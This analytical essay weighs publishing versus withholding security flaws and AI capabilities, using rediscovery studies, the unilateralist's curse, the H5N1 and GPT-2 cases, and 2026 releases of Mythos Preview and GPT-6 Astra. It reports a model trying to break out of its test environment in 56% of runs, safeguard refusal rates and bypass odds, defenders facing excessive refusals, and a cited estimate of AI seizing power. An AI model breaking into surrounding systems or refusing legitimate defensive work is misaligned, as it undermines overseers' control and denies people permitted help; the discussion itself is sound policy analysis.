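Software researchers have argued for decades about what to do when they find a flaw. Supporters of full disclosure publish all the details immediately. In the 1990s they had a good reason, because many companies ignored private reports. Publication embarrassed those companies and let users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. But attackers also learned exactly how to exploit the flaw before the company had time to write and test a repair.

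Most researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sets a deadline, often 90 days, and publishes afterwards. The maker gets a head start but can't put off the fix forever. Some danger remains, because attackers can study the fix and hospitals may be slow to install it.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a 2004 paper by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, argued that finding and repairing security flaws did little good in the long run. Suppose a program has thousands of flaws and an attacker needs only one. Repairing a single flaw leaves the attacker with plenty of others, and announcing the repair shows every attacker how to break into the computers of people who haven't installed it. It might then be safer to leave the flaw alone, provided that nobody else was going to find it. Christopher Cramer (2004), replying on a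 security mailing list, objected that Rescorla had assumed a very low chance of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw or method that its first finder kept secret. Cramer was right that much of the argument depended on this probability, and there was hardly any data on it at the time.

### Swire's account of when openness helps

The legal scholar Peter Swire noticed that software engineers said there was no security through obscurity, while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asks when each slogan is right. In his model, publishing information helps both attackers and defenders to some extent, but it can help one much more than the other.

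An army that publishes a map of its minefield helps the enemy a great deal and is unlikely to get useful suggestions in return. Attackers gain less when programmers publish the code of an open-source program, because flaws in widely used software are hard to hide anyway. Outsiders who read the code may also find flaws and repair them. Publication can also help both sides a great deal. If a bank circulates a description of a new fraud, other banks can block it and other criminals can copy it. Publishing a street map doesn't help either side much, because everyone already has one.

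Swire's model also explains why some secrets lose their value faster than others. A secret protects best against the first attack, and after that its value depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn each time and how easily they can tell one another. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights how much attackers learn. A soldier who steps on a mine finds out where that mine was but is killed or too badly injured to use the information. An attacker with a copy of the hospital's software can try a million inputs over a weekend without the hospital noticing, then tell other attackers which one worked. People who don't know about a hidden microphone learn nothing from being overheard, so secrecy can protect the microphone for years.

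Swire announced the article in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list devoted to full disclosure. He concluded that there was no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, replied that this was simply wrong and asked, "Do you know if I stole your chair today?", meaning that people notice a missing chair but may never notice a hacker. This difference matters to the hospital, which can't learn from attacks it doesn't detect. The model can account for this. If attackers learn from every attempt and defenders from almost none, secrecy soon stops protecting the defenders, and they get little warning. Computers usually differ from buildings in this respect, but that is compatible with Swire's conclusion that they don't have to.

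A company may also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to safety. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. The laboratory might therefore keep its system secret to prevent rivals from copying it, even if publication would make hospitals safer.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

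The best evidence on rediscovery comes from two studies published in 2017, which seem to disagree. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examines about 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group of researchers it calls BUSBY. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that no fix was public when BUSBY found them. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws other people had later found and made public. This happened to 5.76% of BUSBY's stock of flaws in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

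*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined serious flaws reported to the makers of four kinds of software and counted how many of them a different person or team also reported before the maker published a fix. This happened to 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. These are corrected figures. The paper's first version gave a rate that reached 19.6% in 2016, but it had counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports by the same person as rediscoveries.

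The samples differ in ways that would produce a gap even if neither team made mistakes. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws useful for breaking into computers, and may have looked in places or used methods that public researchers didn't. The people in Herr and colleagues' records were often hunting for rewards in the same popular programs with similar tools, so it isn't surprising that they found the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart also asked whether the public had found a flaw that a private group was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues asked whether any two parties had reported the same flaw.

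Other features of *Taking Stock* would make its rates too low. It stops counting when the maker publishes a fix, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. Records can also leave out the second finder. In 2014, two teams discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that had gone unnoticed for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

A small difference in the yearly rate makes a large difference over time. If a fraction r of secrets becomes public each year and the rate stays the same, the fraction still secret after t years is

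(1 − r)^t

| Found each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

The 75% in the top row conflicts with Ablon and Bogart's other results. They also estimated how long each exploit survived before someone else found and published its flaw. Half lasted no more than 5.07 years, and the average was 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that average means about 13.5% become public each year, more than twice the yearly figure of 5.76%. The two results probably differ partly because the yearly figure is a median, which a few very bad years hardly affect. The survival estimate also leaves out flaws whose status was uncertain and flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, whereas the yearly calculation kept both in the stock. For a secret meant to last five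 years, the survival estimate seems the better guide. It gives almost the same answer as the 12.7% row, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

The 20% row is near the top of the range Herr and colleagues found, and compounding it over five years goes beyond their data. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Easy flaws may be rediscovered almost at once, leaving harder ones that last much longer. BUSBY's exploits show a similar pattern: a quarter were gone in about 18 months, but the next quarter took another three and a half years. A constant rate would therefore understate how quickly new secrets get out and overstate it for old ones.

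Neither study can count people who find a flaw and tell nobody. If a criminal rediscovers one of BUSBY's flaws and quietly uses it, the flaw is still counted as secret. The hospital most needs to worry about these people, so every figure here could be too low for its purposes. Secrets can also get out without rediscovery, as EternalBlue did when someone took it from the NSA.

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them. That follows for a single flaw, but a government that keeps many takes a greater risk. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, if rediscoveries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50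 flaws becomes public within a year is about 95%. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the government gains from the flaws and how much damage an attacker could do with them.

### What AI does to these rates

Both studies predate AI systems that can search a large program for flaws by themselves. Suppose a program always contains 1,000 flaws, because new ones replace those that people repair, and outsiders find 57 of them at random each year. A flaw that the laboratory keeps secret has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered each year. If AI helps the outsiders find 200 a year, that chance rises to 20%, and the share of secret flaws that outsiders don't find within five years falls from 75% to 33%.

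Outsiders probably won't search at random, and this could matter more than the total. If everyone runs the same model, it may lead them all to the same flaws. The laboratory's stock would then be much less safe than we would expect from the average, because others with a similar system would find the same flaws. Before such systems existed, Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues gave an early example in ClusterFuzz, Google's system for automatically feeding junk data to Chrome until it crashes. It sometimes found flaws that outsiders also reported, and they warned that malicious users are likely to get hold of a widely available tool too.

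Evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that AI has made flaws easier to find. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Herr and colleagues' Firefox sample contains 472 high-severity or critical flaws from five years, or fewer than four every two weeks. The comparison is rough, because their sample covers only certain releases of Firefox, and a new search method can find a backlog of old flaws only once. But the backlog was evidently large, since in April Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The fact that people have missed a flaw for years is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the flaw will stay hidden.

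These counts measure discovery rather than rediscovery. A closer example comes from July 2025, when Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had already seen signs that attackers were preparing something, so the agent had a hint. The case shows that AI can expose secret flaws, whether attackers or defenders are keeping them secret. Measuring how often this happens would require repeating Ablon and Bogart's method, comparing a closed stock of secret flaws with what current systems find on their own. It seems very likely that the rate has risen, but neither 20% nor any other figure is a measurement of it.

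Faster rediscovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, but finders shouldn't necessarily publish sooner, because people still need time to repair the flaw. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended its payments for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. Good reports also create work. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

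The 90-day deadline was meant for a time when people found flaws more slowly. Suppose the laboratory's system finds 40 flaws a week and the makers of the software can repair 25, so the queue grows by 15 a week. If the makers repair flaws in the order they arrive, any flaw reported after about five months will wait more than 90 days. The laboratory would then have to publish unrepaired flaws or give up the deadline that makes companies hurry. AI can also help write repairs, which would shorten the queue, but someone has to check that a repair doesn't stop the hospital's software from working.

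### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

AI researchers have often borrowed their views on openness from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point to this habit in the debate over text-generating models such as GPT-2 and argue that the lessons of software security may not apply to AI. They set out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and leave the ordinary benefits of science to be judged separately.

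Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, or if they can't apply it. To apply it, they have to come across the publication and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, as when a burglar reads a description of a burglar alarm.

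Defenders may also already know about a flaw, in which case a warning adds little. If they don't, its value depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how fast it can spread. A company can fix its website for every user at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He came from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw can usually expect it to be fixed.

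Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it. Publication makes the most difference to them, because less capable attackers can't use the knowledge and more capable ones would have found it without help. Suppose 10,000 people would like to break into hospitals. A hundred of them could find a flaw themselves, another 900 could exploit it if they read a technical description, and the remaining 9,000 could only run a finished program. Publishing a description would enable 900 more people to break in, and publishing a finished program would enable 9,900 more.

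The same reasoning applies to the parts of an AI publication. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new scientific idea to be most useful to highly skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, and code to be most useful to less skilled groups that couldn't write it from the paper. A model's weights help people who can't afford the computing power to train their own.

AI systems can also move both edges of the zone. If a model can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, publishing the description becomes more dangerous because many of the 9,000 can now use it. Secrecy protects less when a model can find the flaw itself, since many people no longer need the description. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, and the model completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would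 be harder. The result suggests that applying knowledge now takes less skill, but it doesn't show how far either edge has moved for the people who attack hospitals.

### A software flaw, a pathogen and an AI capability

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors lead to quite different conclusions for different kinds of knowledge. The table compares a flaw in the hospital's software, a finding about how to make a virus evade a vaccine, and an AI model that can imitate anyone's voice.

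| Question | Software flaw | Virus finding | Voice-imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite possibly, within a few years | A few expert groups might | Well-funded groups would, but most criminals couldn't train one |
| Could they apply it? | Many could, especially with a finished program | Only with laboratory skills and the right virus | Almost anyone could, if the model is easy to run |
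| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Sometimes not, even after decades of research | Detectors help, but attackers can learn to avoid them |
| How fast does it spread? | Quickly where updates are automatic | Slowly, because people need doses | Slowly, because people have to change their habits |

Openness has worked well for software engineers because attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw even if it is kept secret, and a repair can remove it completely. The case for publishing a flaw is strongest once the repair is ready, so coordinated disclosure tries to delay publication until then.

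Biology differs mainly in the lower half of the table. The human immune system has no designer who can issue an update. HIV still has no vaccine, more than forty years after scientists identified it. Warning people about a finding on such a virus doesn't let them protect themselves. Publication can still be worthwhile where a treatment is achievable, as it seems to have been after the mousepox experiment. Few attackers could apply a virus finding, but a single success could be catastrophic.

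Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits rather than flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The weakness was that employees recognised their boss by his voice, which is normally sensible. A company can require a second check before it pays out money, but a whole society can't easily stop trusting voices. Detection also has limits. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter its articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of the new examples. Detecting a false voice in time might also require software to listen to everyone's calls.

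Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their reasoning seems sound for impersonation, but AI capabilities vary too much for a single rule. The large technology companies that must defend against some kinds of misuse employ many AI researchers and could probably make the relevant discovery themselves, so publication would help them little. A small hospital has no such researchers and might gain a great deal from a tool it could run itself.

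The laboratory's flaw-finding system is an awkward case because it is an AI capability whose targets are software. Every flaw it finds has the features in the software column, so the laboratory can report it privately and expect a repair. The system itself lacks those features. Repairing the hospital's software would not stop someone with a copy of the system from using it on the next version or on another program. If the laboratory published the system, defenders could search their own software with it, but they would have to keep finding and repairing flaws faster than attackers could use them. Openness about individual flaws has a good record, which supports sharing what the system finds but is much weaker evidence about whether to share the system.

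## Deciding whether to publish or withhold

The laboratory can report the flaws privately, but it still has to decide what to do with the system that finds them. Its choices range from never building the system to giving it to everyone. They differ in what attackers get, what defenders can do, and how easily outsiders can check the laboratory's claims.

| Choice | What attackers get | What defenders can do | Outside scrutiny |
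|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build it | Nothing from the laboratory, though someone else may build one | Carry on without a tool that might have helped | Nobody can test whether the danger was real |
| Keep it internal | Nothing, unless they steal it | Rely on the laboratory to search for them | Almost none |
| Warn without details | The knowledge that it is possible | Prepare in general, but repair nothing specific | Outsiders can't test the claim |
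| Tell defenders first | Little, unless someone leaks | Start repairs before attackers start work | Only those who hear can check, and they may have promised secrecy |
| Restrict access | Whatever they can get by fooling the vetting or stealing an account | Use the system, if they are on the list | Approved users can test it, on the laboratory's terms |
| Release in stages | A weaker version, or the full one later | Watch for early misuse before the strongest version is out | It grows with each stage |
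| Publish everything | Everything at once | Use everything too, but in a hurry | Anyone can test it |

A laboratory can combine several of these, for example by letting software makers use the system through a website while it publishes a general warning. It can also release its work in a way that favours defence. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing them more freely than other research. Grover's developers published the code for their fake-news model immediately in 2019, but for several months researchers had to email them to get the larger trained versions.

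Becoming more open later is usually easier than becoming more secretive. The laboratory can close a customer's account, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. This favours starting near the top of the table when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. The argument isn't decisive, because a hospital may suffer an attack in the meantime that the system could have prevented.

It is hard to avoid building a dangerous capability. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release in April 2026, to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. To avoid that ability, the company might have had to give up on making a model that was better at programming.

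### Six months for attackers, four for defenders

Suppose the laboratory finds a way into the hospital's software. Attackers will find it on their own in six months, and the software's makers need four months to fix the flaw once they know about it. The hospital is exposed whenever attackers have the method and its software hasn't been fixed.

If the laboratory publishes today, attackers can start using the method immediately and the makers finish a repair in month four, so the hospital is exposed for four months. If the laboratory tells nobody, attackers find the method in month six. The makers learn of it from the first attacks and finish the repair in month ten, so the hospital is also exposed for four months, but later. If the laboratory tells only the makers today, they finish the repair in month four, two months before attackers find the method, and the hospital is never exposed.

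If no repair is possible, telling the makers first has no such advantage. Publishing exposes the hospital immediately, and withholding delays that exposure by only six months. The delay is of little use unless somebody uses the time, perhaps by arranging for the hospital to run on paper records in an emergency.

The results change with the assumptions. The table gives months of exposure.

| Change to the example | Publish now | Tell nobody | Tell the makers first |
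|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The repair takes nine months | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| The makers leak the method after one month | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody notices the attacks for five months | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Attackers need two months to apply a publication | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Attackers already have the method | 4 | At least 4 | 4 |
| No repair exists | From today on | From month 6 on | From month 6 on |

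Telling the makers first does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, but this depends on the table's assumption that they start work as soon as they hear. If they would take a year to fix the flaw after a private report but two months after a public scandal, publishing would leave two months of exposure and telling them privately would leave six. This is why people who report flaws set deadlines. Publishing may also be better if attackers already have the method, since the hospital could at least disconnect the affected computers.

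Relying on the six-month average can also be misleading. If attackers are equally likely to need three months or nine, telling the makers first leaves one month of exposure in half of all cases, even though the makers need two months less than the average attacker. The table also counts every month of exposure equally, but a month is much worse when thousands of criminals have the method than when a single gang does. Publishing now and telling nobody both leave four months of exposure in the original example, but the months after publication are probably more dangerous.

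The example concerns a single flaw, whereas the laboratory's system would go on finding new ones.

### When any one party can release

The laboratory may not be the only one with the method. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several parties who can each take a step that affects all the others. Even if they all want only the common good, when each acts on its own judgement the step happens more often than it should, because it takes only one party that is too optimistic. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. An EA Forum entry (2022) gives the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia as an example.

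Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous method and releasing it would be a mistake. Each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten laboratories it would be 65%. If they all relied on the same expert, their errors would coincide and the figure would be nearer 10%.

The EA Forum entry lists three remedies: the group can decide together, its members can talk before anyone acts, or each can defer to the others. With these numbers, a majority vote has only a 0.9% chance of going wrong, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong at once.

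A laboratory that can't arrange a vote can still consider why the others haven't published. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Suppose there are five laboratories, each of which judges correctly 90% of the time, and one of them starts out thinking that release is equally likely to be good or bad. Its own study favours release, which makes the odds nine to one in favour. Then it learns that the other four studied the question and decided against release. Each of those decisions is nine times as likely if release is bad, so together they shift the odds by a factor of 6,561, to 729 to one against. The laboratory should conclude that its own study was probably wrong.

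*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts any group of agents. The auction reasoning supports this, since a laboratory that makes the correction will rarely release by mistake. But the correction works only if the other four laboratories' silence is evidence about whether release is good. It is little evidence if they never considered releasing the method or were afraid of lawsuits, and either may be the case.

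The remedies also have drawbacks. If any laboratory can veto a release, one mistaken objection is enough to block a release that would be good. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A majority vote makes this less likely, but it takes time, and asking other laboratories about a secret method tells them where to look. Competing companies that agree not to sell something may also break competition law.

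*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a fair objection to a general rule of deferring to the group, which is worst when the group is wrong. Under such a rule, an engineer who knew her employer was hiding a leak would have to keep quiet if all her colleagues wanted to. History is less useful as a guide to releasing something catastrophic, because nearly all the unilateral actions in the record were ones that civilisation could survive. The case for deferring is therefore strongest when a release could do enormous harm and nobody could reverse it.

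### The argument that someone else will publish

Waiting to publish can be worthwhile even if another group will probably publish the same thing soon, though a laboratory that wants to publish may say this makes restraint pointless. Suppose a method, once published, does ten units of harm a month until a repair arrives in two years, and nothing anyone does changes that date. Publishing today leads to 240 units of harm. If there is an 80% chance that someone else publishes in six months and a 20% chance that nobody does, waiting prevents the first 60 units and, on average, a fifth of the remaining 180. That comes to 96 units, or 40% of the harm.

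Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard whether others are likely to publish, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the others to, they make the same mistake as AI companies that measure marginal risk against their competitors' expected releases.

The weakness of this reply is that a laboratory controls only its own decision. If a tenth laboratory is certain to publish next week, the other nine protect nobody by staying silent, and they may leave defenders with worse information. A rule for the whole field could allow for this by having everyone tell defenders, wait for the repair, and publish earlier only if somebody else already has. Laboratories that followed the rule would never be the first to publish before a repair, and they wouldn't have to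 withhold information that was already public.

Such a rule is good enough for most software flaws, but not if a single publication could lead to a catastrophe, because the harm may be unavoidable by the time the other nine laboratories respond. A field in that position needs something stronger than a custom, such as a law that also applies to the tenth laboratory.

### Bird flu and GPT-2

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.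 The board thought the possible harm from publishing those details outweighed the benefits.

Some flu researchers objected that people who monitor the virus in birds needed to know which mutations to look for. Other scientists thought that nobody should have made the viruses. The board had wanted qualified researchers to receive the full details, but nobody found a practical way to share them only with those researchers. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new evidence, the board voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

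Officials and scientists spent most of the delay deciding what to do. The World Health Organization held a meeting, the American government wrote a policy for reviewing such research, and flu scientists paused similar experiments for a year. The new policy may have made later work safer, but the delay is not known to have produced a vaccine or any other protection against these viruses. It is also hard to say how long full secrecy would have lasted. Two teams had reached similar results within months of each other, so a third probably could have too. A Chinese team reported in 2013 that it had made related viruses that spread between guinea pigs, but by then it had access to both papers.

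OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 now looks quaint because later models write so much better. In February 2019, the company released a small version of this text generator but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from software security. The company released larger versions over the following months and the largest that November.

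Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his team later published a similar model, he said such models were dangerous and gave this as a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the largest GPT-2 in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement, to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

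The students showed that people with modest resources could copy the model, but not that spammers would have done so. Once the students published their copy, spammers no longer needed to make their own. This is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse, since any one of several groups could have made such a model public.

OpenAI used the nine months to study the model. It worked with outside researchers to test how credible people found the model's writing, and built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, but it had few drawbacks, and OpenAI couldn't have known in February how little misuse there would be.

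### Restricting Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic reasoned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. This resembles telling the makers first in the six-month example, except that here the makers received the tool as well as the warnings.

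On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had repaired 75. Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number: many of the reports were recent, it had probably missed some unannounced repairs, and the maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down, had too much work.

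Anthropic expected its existing scans to yield nearly 3,900 genuine serious flaws in open-source software. If the 75 repairs took about six weeks, repairing all the expected flaws would take about six years at that pace, or about seven months at ten times the pace. These estimates are rough because the scans had begun before April and Anthropic expected repairs to speed up. Companies that own their code can move much faster. For example, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

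In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update (2026)*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details. His denial seems too strong, since Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Anthropic's previous model. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

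Schneier's complaint about the missing details is harder to answer. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, for many of the unrepaired flaws. The hash will let anyone confirm later that the company had written the document by April, but it doesn't let them judge today whether the flaw is real or serious. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) objects that nobody outside the company can reproduce the most impressive claims, and says that much cheaper public models can reproduce the examples Anthropic chose to show.

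The security company VulnCheck reports that Anthropic had passed on fewer than 10% of the findings to maintainers, and that, before hearing from Anthropic, maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws it later revealed. One would expect this if others were searching the same software. It suggests that some of the flaws were never as secret as the hashes implied, and that a finder who can't report flaws quickly enough loses part of the head start.

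The partners had a head start over other defenders as well. They had asked for confidentiality agreements, which at first limited what they could share. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic later changed the terms so that partners could share important findings more widely. A hospital that wasn't on the list benefited when a partner fixed software the hospital used, but it couldn't use Mythos to search its own software.

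### Releasing Astra with limits

OpenAI instead put GPT-6 Astra on general sale but limited what most customers could do with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by a larger group of vetted defenders. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, says the model went to selected organisations on 3 September and would reach paying ChatGPT users and programmers over the following days.

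OpenAI said it released Astra because its safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently. In May, Anthropic had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Both could be right, since OpenAI had over three months to improve its safeguards, but in each case the company selling the model judged whether the safeguards were strong enough.

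OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and used the time mainly to improve its own product and training systems. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, isolated its training runs more strictly, and added monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task. In a test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

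Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not keep out a patient attacker, because at least one of ten independent attempts at the same odds would get past them about 59% of the time. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts.

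Defenders made the opposite complaint. In August, while Astra's release was on hold, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, and a new specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, through its Daybreak programme. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

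In November the company added GPT-6 Cyber, again for a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. It also reports that some security researchers complain that the limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. How serious this disadvantage is depends on how good the open-weight models are.

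### How long the head start lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. If the institute's range applies to Mythos Preview and Astra, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, and with Astra between January and April 2027.

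These dates are rough. Developers sometimes train open models on the answers of closed ones, so restricting access to a closed model may lengthen the gap between them. An open model may also match a closed one on tests but be less useful in a real attack. Some attackers won't wait for open weights if they can steal a closed model or get past its safeguards.

Closed competitors can catch up sooner. In May, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the strongest model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. On 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra, although it suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training. The first model whose maker claims it is better than Astra at most cybersecurity tasks came two months later, also from OpenAI. Neither comparison shows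 when a criminal could first use an equally capable model without restrictions.

A head start of four to seven months is close to the six months in the worked example. It is long enough to repair a single flaw, since the serious ones that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to fix. It may not be long enough for volunteers, who are asking for fewer reports, to handle thousands of them. It is far too short to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine in the usual way, so a similar head start in biology would do little unless the preparations had started earlier.

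Of the four delays, only Anthropic's went mainly into repairs. OpenAI's safeguards, which make Astra refuse attackers' requests, protect people only until attackers can run an equally good model on their own computers. Repairs keep working after that, but safeguards also cover flaws that nobody has found yet. A company with six months would do best to work on both. OpenAI is partly attempting this with its November model, and says it now uses a significant share of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free.

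### Who should decide

So far, the developer has usually decided. Among these four cases, the exception is bird flu, where a government board advised the journals but could not stop them from publishing. Developers know their models better than anyone else and can act quickly, but they also have a financial interest in the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay, and flyingpenguin notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while outsiders still couldn't verify its claims.

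Commercial interest can favour either releasing a model or withholding it. A company can gain customers by releasing early, or it can gain publicity by calling the model too dangerous to release and charge more for restricted access. In both cases the company collects the revenue, while much of the damage from a mistake falls on people who aren't its customers. If a model enables an attack that costs hospitals $100 million and the developer expects to pay only a tenth of that, a release that earns it $20 million looks profitable. The hospitals have no say in the decision, and the developer's competitors may be making the same calculation.

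People who agree on how many deaths a release would cause can still disagree about whether to publish, so it matters who decides. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The author still thinks the benefits are probably greater, because open weights help outside researchers study how to control later systems, and puts the chance that AI systems eventually seize power at roughly 30%. A reader who put that chance at 1% could accept the same estimate of deaths and conclude that the harms are greater.

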